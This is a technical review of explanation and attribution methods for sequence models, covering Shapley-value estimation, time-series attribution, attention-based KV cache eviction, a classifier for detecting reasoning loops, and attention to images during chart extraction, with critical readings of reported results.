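This is the regression used in Kernel SHAP, a standard way of estimating Shapley values from a sample of subsets. It gives Shapley values only if subsets of each size appear in the right proportions, which means very small and very large subsets must be the most common. The subsets from a single run are related to each other, so Kariyappa and colleagues calculate how often to use each kind of mask to get close to those proportions, and correct the remaining difference with the weights $w(S)$.

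The airline classifier is bidirectional, so a single run can't produce several predictions. If the chat is short, though, the operator can run the classifier on every subset of it.

### Results on seven tasks

Kariyappa and colleagues tested both versions on GPT-2 models of three sizes and on Llama-2 7B, with 500 texts from each of seven tasks. They started with a fully masked text and revealed the words or sentences one by one, from highest credit to lowest. They plotted the probability of the correct class at each step and measured the area under the curve. A larger area means the method better identified the inputs that support the correct class.

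| Task | Random order | Last-layer attention | Single run | Kernel SHAP | Several runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.855 | 0.873 | 0.951 | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| Single sentences, positive or negative | 0.756 | 0.754 | 0.840 | 0.899 | 0.946 |
| News topics | 0.763 | 0.855 | 0.817 | 0.778 | 0.867 |
| Financial tweets | 0.763 | 0.808 | 0.814 | 0.821 | 0.847 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 0.583 | 0.627 | 0.747 | 0.816 | 0.887 |
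| Emotion in tweets | 0.624 | 0.715 | 0.869 | 0.871 | 0.929 |
| Whether a document supports a claim | 0.699 | 0.781 | 0.879 | 0.811 | 0.921 |

The single-run method needs about as little computation as reading off the attention weights, and beats them on six of the seven tasks, although its lead on financial tweets is too small to mean much. Attention does better on news topics, possibly because the first few words of a news article often reveal its topic, so later words that point to the same topic hardly change the prediction and get little credit. Similarly, if a user typed "check refund status" three times and the first message had already raised the probability, the next two would get little credit.

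The multi-pass version did best on every task. It used two runs per input, the same number as Kernel SHAP.

In a second test, Kariyappa and colleagues revealed the inputs with the lowest credit first, so a lower area was better. The multi-pass version again did best on all seven tasks. Its largest gain over earlier methods was for emotion in tweets, where the area fell from 0.337 to 0.214. The paper reports this as a 57.5% reduction, but the drop is 36.5% of the starting value.

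These tests favour methods that mask inputs, since the tests mask inputs too. They also compare the methods with attention from one run rather than an attention history. The order of the text can matter a great deal for the single-run method. For the last task in the table, Kariyappa and colleagues put the claim before the document, so that the model would have the claim to check while it processed the document.

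Masked texts may also be unlike anything in the model's training data. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) shows how this can mislead, using data in which the second value is always a fixed multiple of the first. One of its models includes a term that cancels out whenever this rule holds, so the first value has no separate effect on any real prediction. Kernel SHAP still gives the first value an importance of 0.20, because it tests the model on combinations that break the rule. Prefixes of a live chat don't have this problem, since the chat did exist in each of those states.

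### Methods for time series

Researchers who work with medical and industrial measurements have developed similar methods. FIT, introduced in *What went wrong and when?* (2020), scores new measurements by how far they shift the predicted distribution. For a set $S$ of the measurements at time $t$, the score is

$$I(S, t) = \mathrm{KL}\left(P_t \parallel P_{t-1}\right) - \mathrm{KL}\left(P_t \parallel P_{t-1,S}\right)$$

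$P_t$ is the prediction from everything up to time $t$, $P_{t-1}$ is the prediction without the newest measurements, and $P_{t-1,S}$ is the prediction when only the new measurements in $S$ are added. The score is high if the measurements in $S$ account for most of the change in prediction. In a chat, each step adds only one message, so the second term is zero and the score is the size of the change. For the sarcastic chat, the scores are 0.03, 0 and 1.66, so turn 3 also ranks highest under FIT.

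FIT scores a measurement only by its effect when it arrives, a limitation that reviewers of *What went wrong and when?* pointed out. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, introduced WinIT to capture delayed effects. To find how much a measurement at time $a$ affects the prediction at a later time $b$, WinIT compares two removals:

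$$I(a, b) = i_a^b - i_{a+1}^b$$

Here $i_a^b$ is the change in the prediction at time $b$ when WinIT replaces all values of that variable from $a$ to $b$ with plausible ones from a generative model. Subtracting $i_{a+1}^b$ leaves the part due to time $a$. WinIT replaces the later values too because they often reveal the earlier one. For example, a patient's heart rate at noon is a good predictor of the heart rate at 11. The final score averages $I(a,b)$ over a window of later predictions.

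Leung and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which a spike in one variable changes the label. They scored each method on how well it found the spike, with 1 being perfect. When the label changed immediately, FIT scored 0.803 and WinIT scored 1.0. When the label changed two steps after the spike, FIT scored 0.002 and WinIT scored 0.996.

A delayed effect differs from a change of meaning, however. The spike changes the later label whatever happens in between, whereas "Great service as always" leads to an escalation only if the user complains afterwards. With one message per step, WinIT's two removals leave only prefixes of the chat. If the operator deletes the removed messages instead of generating replacements, $I(1,3)$ is −0.14 for the sarcastic chat, so WinIT doesn't credit turn 1 either.

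*TIMING* (2025) notes that FIT and WinIT also measure only the size of an effect. They therefore don't distinguish a message that raised the predicted probability of escalation from one that lowered it.

Some newer methods divide each change in the prediction among old and new inputs. *DeltaSHAP* adapts Shapley values to explain changes between consecutive predictions for hospital patients, giving each input's contribution a direction as well as a size. *Delta-XAI* adapts 14 existing explanation methods to the same task and adds a new one called SWING. According to *AdaptiveDeltaXAI* (Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues, 2026), SWING divides the credit for each of two consecutive predictions among the measurements behind it, matches the measurements by time and subtracts one set of credits from the other. The differences add up to approximately the change in the prediction. SWING's approach is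 close to comparing the Shapley values of the sarcastic chat before and after turn 3, so it could in principle give some of the credit to turn 1.

The evidence for SWING is mixed. Rajkumar and colleagues compared five methods by perturbing the inputs to 50 temperature predictions, and SWING did not perform best.

*DynSurvX* (2026) uses Shapley values to explain survival predictions that doctors update as new measurements come in. It divides each patient's measurements into time intervals and gives each interval a value, which shows when a measurement mattered and how much.

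### Cutting off the end of a sequence

Researchers can also track predictions over a whole dataset by cutting off the end of every sequence and measuring how accuracy falls. In *Understanding Cell Fate Decisions with Temporal Attention*, Bürger, Dias Gomes and colleagues (2026) did this alongside an analysis of attention. Their Transformer takes microscope videos of cancer cells, with a frame every 30 minutes, and predicts whether a cell will divide or die. During training they randomly masked the ends of some videos, so the model had learned to handle missing endings.

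The table shows the average final attention on each frame, counting back from the end, in videos of cells treated with a cancer drug. The averages are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The table also shows the share of each kind of cell that the model classified correctly.

| | Dividing cells | Dying cells |
|---|---|---|
| Frame with the most attention | The last | The 5th before the event |
| Attention further back | 0.22 at the 10th frame before | 0.42 at the 30th frame before |
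| Correct with the whole video | 96.3% | 95.5% |
| Correct with only the last 5 frames | 94.2% | 68.7% |
| Correct without the last 50 frames | 34.2% | 89.3% |

Both analyses show the same main difference between dividing and dying cells. Attention is concentrated at the end of the video for dividing cells, while it is more spread out for dying cells. The last five frames are nearly enough to predict division, but the model needs more of the video to predict death.

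They differ on how much the final frames matter for dividing cells. Cutting the last 25 frames removes the whole attention peak, yet the model still recognises 83.9% of these cells. The attention profile shows which frames the model weights heavily when it has the ending, but the model can often use earlier frames if the ending is missing. Bürger and colleagues took the attention profile only from complete videos. Saving the attention weights from the shortened runs too would give an attention history, and could show which frames gain attention when the last ones are removed.

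Without the last 50 frames, the model labels 89.3% of the dying cells correctly, but it also labels 65.8% of the dividing cells as dying. Its accuracy averaged over the two kinds of cell is only 61.8%, where guessing would give 50%. The 89.3% may therefore mostly reflect a default answer of "dying" rather than very early warning signs. With 20 frames removed, the average accuracy is 89.8%, which is much better evidence that the model can predict a cell's fate 10 hours ahead.

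### What each method costs

By the time a chat with $N$ turns escalates, the airline classifier has already run on all $N$ prefixes. The table shows how many more runs each method needs.

| Method | Extra runs | 3 turns | 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention history | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in prediction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaving out each turn once | $N - 1$ | 2 | 7 |
| Exact Shapley values | $2^N - N - 1$ | 4 | 247 |

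For a three-turn chat, the median length in the airline data, leaving out each older turn adds only 4 steps in each direction to the 6 the classifier has already taken. Even exact Shapley values need four extra runs. The 2018 shading took 0.9 milliseconds per chat, but a few more runs of a small recurrent network would hardly delay the user either.

The operator also needs an explanation only when a chat escalates. Monitoring systems that explain every prediction have a harder task. SWING requires 260 gradient calculations per explanation in Rajkumar and colleagues' setup, so they compute a new explanation only when the prediction moves unexpectedly, the inputs drift or the last explanation gets too old. In between, the screen shows the last explanation, labelled as old. In a simulated data centre, this approach cut the average time per prediction from 62.6 to 9.75 milliseconds.

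In a causal model, tracking the change in the prediction takes almost no extra computation, even for long sequences, so speed alone is no reason to use an attention history instead.

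## Attention histories in language models

In a language model, each new token brings a new query, so the attention history can hold information that its last row lacks. The history also has a practical use in managing memory. The model stores a key and a value for every earlier token. It compares later queries with the keys to compute attention scores, and uses the resulting weights to mix the values. Jana, Nishad and Singh (2026) calculate in *Moment-KV* that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model needs 128 KB to store the key and value data for each token, or nearly 13 GB for 100,000 tokens. When memory runs short, the operator has to delete some of this data permanently, and later tokens can't attend to the tokens it belonged to.

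To delete tokens well, the operator has to guess which ones the model will use later. One rule keeps the tokens with the most attention at the latest step, and another also counts attention from earlier steps. If the second rule leads to more correct answers with the same amount of memory, the history held useful information that the latest step lacked. This is a harder test than asking reviewers whether attention shading looks right, because a maths problem has a correct answer and the model can't look at a deleted token again.

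### Tokens that lose attention and regain it

*LazyEviction* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined attention maps from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning. More than 80% of the maps contained tokens that lost attention and regained it many steps later. In one maths problem, these tokens included the conditions stated in the question and the model's intermediate results. A rule that deletes tokens with low attention at the latest step could delete such a token before it regains attention.

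The researchers also recorded each token's longest gap between two steps at which its attention weight reached a threshold. This gap was longer than one step for over 90% of tokens. For a related Qwen model, which gave answers of up to 8,000 tokens to competition problems, 80% of the gaps were shorter than 175 steps.

The threshold is low, however. It was 0.0005 in the experiments with the Llama model, and a question and answer from the school maths set GSM8K averaged 344 tokens. If attention were divided equally among that many tokens, each would receive about 0.003, so a token could reach the threshold with a sixth of an equal share. The 90% therefore probably includes many tokens that never received much attention.

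Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *G-KV*, measured how much the set of important tokens changes. They split the last 512 tokens of each answer to a set of maths problems into four windows and listed the earlier tokens that each window attended to most. The list for the last window differed from the lists for the other three, and the difference grew as the lists got shorter. When each list held 55% of the tokens, the three earlier lists together contained nearly 95% of the tokens in the last one.

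That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because three random lists of 55% would together contain about 91% of all tokens, and so about 91% of any fourth list. Some of the growing difference would also appear with random lists, since two random lists of 10% overlap much less than two of 55%. The deletion experiments are better evidence, because they measure whether the choice of tokens affects the answers.

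### Latest attention against total attention

LazyEviction uses the gaps to predict whether a token will regain attention. If $m$ is a token's longest gap so far and $g$ is the number of steps since it last reached the threshold, its score is

$$I = e^{-g/m} + \frac{1}{m}$$

Suppose two tokens have received little attention for the last 100 steps. The first once regained attention after 175 such steps, so its score is 0.57. The second had never before gone more than 20 steps with little attention, so its score is 0.06 and the system deletes it first.

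Zhang and colleagues compared this with two simpler rules, TOVA and H2O. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Within each column, all three rules used a cache (the stored keys and values) of the same size, but the size differed between the two models.

| Rule for keeping tokens | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, MATH-500 | Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 74.7 | 62.0 | 91.7 | 86.4 |
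| Attention at the latest step (TOVA) | 66.3 | 56.2 | 80.1 | 79.0 |
| Total attention so far (H2O) | 62.2 | 56.0 | 89.4 | 81.2 |
| Gaps in attention (LazyEviction) | 72.7 | 60.4 | 90.1 | 84.6 |

Total attention does better than the latest step on the Qwen model and worse on the Llama model, so using the history doesn't always beat using only the latest step. LazyEviction does best in every column, though part of its lead comes from deleting tokens in batches, which lets it keep a few more tokens between deletions. In a separate test on GSM8K with a cache of 192 tokens, its lead over the latest-step rule fell from 3.2 points to 2.3 when that rule also deleted in batches.

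Totalling the attention each token has received favours older tokens. Suppose every new token spreads its attention equally over the whole sequence so far. After 1,000 tokens, the first token has a total of 7.5 and the 501st has 0.7, although they received equal attention whenever both were present. The first token received attention over more steps, and much of its total came from early steps, when attention was divided among few tokens.

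### How quickly to forget

A common remedy is to let old attention fade. Liao and colleagues cut the cache to 512 tokens each time the model has written another 128. They keep the newest 16 tokens and the 496 others with the highest scores. The score of token $i$ at round $r$ is

$$F_r(i) = \max\left(0.8\, F_{r-1}(i),\ \frac{S_r(i)}{\max_j S_r(j)}\right)$$

where $S_r(i)$ is the average attention on the token from the newest 16. A token that had the top score once and no attention afterwards goes from 1 to 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51 over the next three rounds.

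At this cache size, adding the history improved existing methods by 5% to 20%. Scores computed without the history favoured tokens near the end of the text, and adding it spread the tokens kept more evenly across the whole answer.

Moment-KV instead updates its scores after every token, multiplying the old score by a factor $\alpha$ and adding the new attention weight. Jana and colleagues tested it on long answers to a series of questions, about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens in all. The table shows the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of questions, with room in the cache for the prompt plus 1,024 or 512 tokens.

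| Rule for keeping tokens | 4,000 tokens, room for 1,024 | 4,000 tokens, room for 512 | 8,000 tokens, room for 1,024 | 8,000 tokens, room for 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 59.6 | 59.6 | 53.4 | 53.4 |
| The first few tokens and the newest | 59.2 | 57.3 | 50.5 | 48.9 |
| Total attention so far, plus recent tokens | 58.0 | 51.6 | 50.4 | 38.9 |
| Current attention, plus recent tokens | 58.9 | 58.6 | 53.1 | 46.2 |
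| Fading history (Moment-KV) | 60.3 | 59.9 | 52.2 | 49.6 |

The fading history does best in three of the four columns. But in the hardest case, it leads by only 0.7 points over a rule that doesn't use attention and keeps the first few tokens and the newest. In the first column it even beats keeping everything by 0.7 points, so differences of this size probably don't mean much. Total attention does much worse than the other rules in the last column. Unlike the last two rules, it can delete parts of the prompt, but so can the rule that doesn't use attention, which scores 10 points higher.

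Jana and colleagues also chose $\alpha$ separately for each task and cache size. For the Llama results in the table, the values range from 0.30 to 0.98. At 0.98, half of a token's old score remains after 34 steps. At 0.30, less than a tenth remains after two steps, so the rule is almost the same as using the latest snapshot. Jana and colleagues report that accuracy changes little over a broad range of values, so the tuning may not matter much, but the tests don't identify one best length of history.

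Scores decay at very different rates in the two methods. In Liao and colleagues' version, a score halves after about 400 tokens. A token that returns after a gap of 175 steps would still have at least 64% of its old score in their version, compared with 3% in Moment-KV with $\alpha$ at 0.98.

### Following attention from token to token

A token can also matter indirectly, when the newest token attends to a second token that drew on the first. Kim and Park (2026), in *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, account for this with a version of PageRank, the method that Google developed to rank web pages by their links. The attention weights serve as the links:

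$$r^{(k+1)} = \alpha\, r^{(k)} P + (1-\alpha)\, u$$

Here $u$ holds the starting scores, each row of $P$ holds one token's attention weights, and $\alpha$ is 0.85. Suppose the newest token gives 0.9 of its attention to token B and 0.1 to token A. Suppose also that B gave 0.6 of its attention to A and 0.4 to itself, and that A attended only to itself. After one step, A's score rises from 0.10 to 0.56, because most of what B contributes may have come from A.

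They tested directly whether such scores predict later attention. They took five passages of 4,096 tokens from a collection of essays and picked 25 positions in each. At each position, they scored the recent tokens and compared the scores with the attention those tokens received afterwards. Scores that followed the links predicted later attention better than attention from the current position alone, how recent a token was, or how often it had appeared. Deleting tokens by these scores also changed the model's output less.

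The results on maths problems are mixed. With a cache one-eighth of the maximum answer length, the better of Kim and Park's two versions answered 52.4% of the MATH-500 problems correctly, compared with 34.8% for the rule that uses attention at the latest step. On a harder set of 30 problems, the latest-step rule solved 11 at that cache size and the better version of the new method solved 7. The model solved 9 with the full cache, so chance probably explains much of the difference. Kim and Park didn't compare their method with total attention.

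The full method also multiplies each token's attention score by the length of its value vector, because a token with a large value adds more to the mixture. On a set of reading tasks with half the cache deleted, the product scored 48.8, compared with 48.5 for value-vector length alone and 45.0 for attention alone, so attention added almost nothing. It added more with 90% of the cache deleted, when the product scored 39.1, length alone 35.2 and attention alone 35.9. Using attention from the last 256 tokens instead of the last 64 lowered the 39.1 to 38.0, so a longer history didn't help.

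### Useful later or responsible for the answer

Deletion can test an explanation by showing whether an input affected a decision, but these experiments measure which tokens the model can do without from then on. A token may have affected an earlier decision but no longer be needed. Suppose a maths problem mentions 3 coaches with 40 seats each, and the model writes "120 seats". Deleting the 3 and the 40 at that point need not harm the rest of the answer, although they are the reason for the 120. A good deletion rule may therefore discard the tokens that explain the 120.

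Conversely, a model may need a token to keep its sentences coherent even though the token has no bearing on the final answer. Because the experiments delete hundreds of tokens at once and average accuracy over many problems, they don't show which token mattered in any one problem. Jana and colleagues describe attention as a practical stand-in for importance that may not always capture what is relevant.

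Deleting a token also ends its attention history, so nobody can see whether the token would have regained attention. A history recorded while deleting tokens therefore shows fewer of them regaining attention than one recorded with every token kept.

### A classifier that reads the history

An attention history can also be the input to a classifier. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, built one called RADAR to detect when a reasoning model is wasting computation. It sorts each run into one of four states:

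- Direct answering: the model never goes back over its work.
- Effective reflection: it checks or corrects itself one to five times and makes progress.
- Excessive reflection: it reconsiders more than five times and adds little.
- Persistent looping: it repeats the same text until it reaches the limit on output length.

RADAR uses three numbers. The first is the slope of a straight line fitted to the share of attention on the prompt at each step. The second takes the tokens that occur in both the prompt and the model's own text, and compares the attention they receive in each place. It is low if the model attends mostly to different tokens in the two places, as it might when it repeatedly attends to a phrase it has just written. The third is the logarithm of the number of tokens written so far. A linear layer with a softmax turns the three numbers into a probability for each state.

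(The paper describes the first number as attention to the prompt, but its formula adds up attention to the generated text. The two shares sum to 1, apart from one token at the boundary, so swapping them mostly just reverses the sign of the slope. The classifier would work about equally well either way, but a reader could get the direction of the trend wrong.)

Across five models, RADAR labelled an average of 89.8% of runs correctly (micro-F1). It could also give early warning. In successful attacks that posed a problem with a missing premise, the model started repeating itself after 4,447 tokens on average, while RADAR's combined probability for the two bad states passed 50% after 450 tokens.

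Some of this accuracy may come from recognising the type of prompt. The examples of excessive reflection came from Recur, an attack designed to cause it. When Recur failed, the correct label was one of the two normal states, but RADAR got only 18% of these runs right on one model and none on two others. On a fourth, GLM-4.7-Flash, it labelled every failed attack as excessive reflection, but the results table lists this group as 100% correct. Counting these runs as wrong would lower that model's score from 93.8% to 82.7% and the average to about 87.5%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that the attack had affected the model's reasoning even without causing a loop, and they show a run in which the model repeatedly expresses doubt about a sum it has already solved. That may be right for some runs, but the classifier could also have learned to recognise Recur prompts.

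### How much length alone would predict

A run's length should be a strong clue to which of the four states it is in. A run is labeled looping only if it reaches the output limit of about 16,000 tokens. Depending on the model, direct answers average between 639 and 1,385 tokens, and answers with effective reflection average between 1,528 and 2,702. The length of a finished run could therefore often be enough to tell these three states apart. For example, RADAR correctly classified all the successful missing-premise attacks, but these were looping runs, which length alone could also have identified.

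Zhang, Wang and colleagues reply that RADAR often warns early. Across four kinds of attack, the combined probability of the bad states passed 50% after 61 to 997 tokens on average, when a normal answer could still be in progress. This is good evidence that RADAR doesn't just detect long outputs. But these averages cover only successful attacks, so they don't show how many normal runs had also passed 50% by then.

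Removing the third number wouldn't remove length from the classifier, because the slope also depends on length. Suppose a model spreads its attention equally over all tokens and the prompt has 100 tokens. The prompt's share falls from 1 to 0.50 over the first 100 tokens of output, an average drop of 0.005 per token. Over 10,000 tokens it falls to 0.01, an average drop of 0.0001. The slope depends on the length of the prompt too. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average drop over the first 100 tokens of output would be 0.0009 per token. Different types of prompt could therefore have different slopes even if the model always spread its attention equally.

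The paper doesn't report a classifier that uses length alone. Training one would show how much of the 89.8% the attention adds. It would also help to compare only runs that have reached, say, 500 tokens in response to the same type of prompt.

### Attention to an image while copying a chart

Goel, Das and Takahashi (2026) used controls of this kind in *Losing Sight of the Image in Long Chart Extraction*. They asked models to list the coordinates of every point in scatter plots. Accuracy fell as the output grew. For a version of Gemma 4 31B they had trained on such charts, the share of correct points was 13 percentage points lower in the last quarter of the output than in the first.

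They then recorded how this model divided its attention among the image, the prompt text and the coordinates it had already written. Attention to the image fell as the output grew for all 50 real charts. This decline alone does not show that the model stops using the image or that it makes mistakes for that reason.

Part of the fall, however, is dilution, which shrinks attention to the image and to the prompt text in the same proportion. To remove this effect, Goel and colleagues measured attention to the image as a share of attention to the whole prompt. This share fell in 38 of the 50 charts, compared with about 25 expected if rises and falls were equally likely. Attention therefore does shift away from the image, but in fewer charts than those where the raw weights fall.

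Another of their experiments suggests that competition from earlier output doesn't by itself cause mistakes. They gave the model the beginning of a correct answer, 20 to 200 points long, and let it continue from the same place in the chart. It got 56.7% of the next 50 points right when given 20 points and 58.0% when given 200.

Comparisons of correct and wrong points also need to control for position in the output, because attention to the image and accuracy both fall over time. Suppose 60% of the points in the first half of an output are correct and attention to the image is 0.50, while in the second half 40% are correct and attention is 0.30. Within each half, correct and wrong points get the same attention. Over the whole output, correct points still average 0.42 and wrong ones 0.38, so attention seems to predict mistakes even though the gap comes only from position. When Goel and colleagues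 compared points at the same position, the difference between correct and wrong ones was 0.1 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

Attention to the image did change when the output broke down completely. Sometimes the model stopped following the chart and wrote an invented grid or copied an earlier series of points. In synthetic charts, attention to the image was 5.8 percentage points lower after such a breakdown than just before it, comparing points within the same stretch of 50. The difference was larger with longer stretches because they included more of the general decline.
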